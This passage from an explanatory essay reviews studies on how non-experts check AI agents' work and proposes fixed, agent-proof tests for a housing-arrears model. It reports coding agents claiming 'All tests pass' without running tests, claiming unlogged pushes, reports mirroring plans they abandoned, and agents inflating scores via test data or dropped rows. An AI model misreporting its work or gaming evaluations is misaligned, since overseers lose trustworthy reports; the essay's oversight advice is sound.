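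In a second study, Detjen and colleagues compared a code notebook with a no-code tool in which people assemble a project from visual blocks. People found the no-code tool more enjoyable and stimulating, but workload and willingness to use the tools did not differ significantly between the two.

A person can therefore learn to include a step called "hold back test data" without learning which rows to hold back. Knowing that the step exists is still useful, because an officer can then ask whether an agent did it. Someone who has only seen finished models may not know to ask.

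### Checking the agent's steps

Many agents also show a trace, a step-by-step record of what they did. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 people with data-analysis experience check answers that an AI assistant had worked out from real datasets. The screen showed the assistant's explanation, and people could open the code and the intermediate tables. Most of the answers contained a subtle error. For example, a list of the top-rated Nivea products left out everything sold as "Nivea Men".

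The analysts usually began by following the assistant's steps and often turned to the data when something looked wrong. Some found problems using everyday knowledge. One noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought that 2,800 flights in a day "felt like a lot". An arrears officer could check a list of tenants in the same way. But following the steps gave some people false reassurance. One analyst doubted a results table, compared the explanation and code with the data, and wrongly concluded that it "looked more or less correct". Gu and colleagues aimed to describe how people check rather than measure how many errors they catch.

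*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) later measured this in three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents, so novices might do worse.

In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

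The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52 percent with a cited text, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. According to their comments, people often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. This may explain the flowchart's poor result, since a flowchart shows little except the process.

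For the third study, the researchers built a layered display with the checklist below the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took people to the corresponding step. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the layered display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Layered trace |
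|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with either display. They seemed to work faster with the layered trace, though with so few people the difference could be chance. The layered trace also made them more confident when they missed an error. With the ordinary trace, they were noticeably less confident in those cases than when they rightly accepted an answer, but this difference disappeared with the layered trace, so a manager's doubts would no longer have been a useful warning. The study may have understated the layered trace's benefits, because people could search the web and many did the task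 themselves.

The ticks on the checklist probably contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, but they based it on the agent's own account. The checklist made the agent's claims easier to read but did not test them, so people saw a green tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement.

### The builder's own summary

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' claims with their actions in 5,851 recorded sessions in which software developers used coding agents. In each session, separate software had logged the agent's actions, so the researchers had a record that the agent had not written. They measured how much of it the agent's final report left out:

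$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that the report refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

On average, reports left out a 0.906 share of actions, mentioning about one in eleven. This is less alarming than it looks because the reports were short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims, each of which the researchers matched to at most one action. Even an honest report of that length could cover only about 7 percent of the actions. A good summary should also leave out most actions, and the measure gives opening a file the same weight as deleting 150 tenants.

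The study also found that agents' reports tended to match their actions when they had kept to their stated plans. More worryingly, the further they had strayed, the more their reports resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison used only six broad kinds of action, such as reading and editing files, so it can't show that any particular statement was false. Still, if an arrears officer approves a plan that includes a separate test set, a report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the agent followed it.

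Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had not run any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared copy of the code, but the log showed no push. The agents may not have been trying to deceive anyone, but a manager who relied on their reports would have been misinformed.

It is unclear how often this happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge the claims that simple rules could not match to the log, which gave an overall unsupported rate of 35.3 percent. They then checked 99 of the model's judgments by hand and agreed with only 56 percent. The model had rated 67 percent of those claims as supported, but the human check supported only 36 percent, so they drew no conclusions from the overall rate. This result is a reason not to rely on a second language model to check the first, because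 the second may be too lenient and a non-expert has no easy way to find out.

### Checks the agent does not control

An agent that can see the test data can improve its score without improving the model, for instance by training on the test rows. The housing office can prevent this by setting aside 1,000 past tenancies before the agent starts work. When the model is finished, a short, fixed program gives it those tenancies without their outcomes, collects its predictions and counts the errors. A missing prediction counts as an error, so the agent can't improve the score by dropping the 150 tenants with no recorded income. Because the program is fixed, the agent also can't switch to a metric that makes the model look better.

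The office has no technician to write such a program, but the AutoML tool's supplier could include the program, as long as the agent can't alter it. The office should also use the 1,000 tenancies only once, because picking the best of several attempts would again favor lucky ones.

A separate test would not expose a leaky column such as "payment plan agreed", which the officer still has to remove. The test also cannot show that the model predicts the wrong outcome, unless somebody outside the agent has defined the right one.

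Simple counts can expose some of the agent's other choices. Lee and colleagues suggest placing figures calculated directly from the original data beside the AI's output. For the housing model, one line might read "5,000 tenancies in your file, 4,250 used". The officer can then see that 750 are missing and ask to see them. But Lee and colleagues point out that matching figures show that two calculations are consistent, not that either is correct.

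### Agents as patient explainers

Agents could still be very useful to overseers as explainers. The pharmaceutical experts whom Suh and colleagues interviewed held back from asking data scientists questions. An overseer can ask an agent to explain precision repeatedly, using the office's own tenants as examples, without having to feel embarrassed.

Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, put a chat assistant next to the controls of NovaClass, a tool for training models that sort text into categories. In one task, 17 of 24 people worked out that a model performed badly because some categories had far more examples than others. The assistant was the most used tool (15 people), just ahead of the data analysis page (14) and the confusion matrix (13). Everyone had all the tools, so the study can't show how much the assistant helped, and only eight of the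 24 had never trained a model before. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, language-model explanations helped most on logic questions, where readers could check the argument against the text.

NovaClass builds its models with a fixed procedure, so its assistant was explaining work it had not done. The housing office could copy this arrangement by having an agent explain the error counts from the separate test program. The agent could, for example, show the officer ten of the 90 missed tenants and ask what they have in common.

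When the officer has to question the agent that built the model, asking for records is safer than asking for reasons. The officer can compare a list of the excluded tenants with the original spreadsheet, whereas the agent will give a sensible-sounding reason for excluding them whether or not the choice was sensible.
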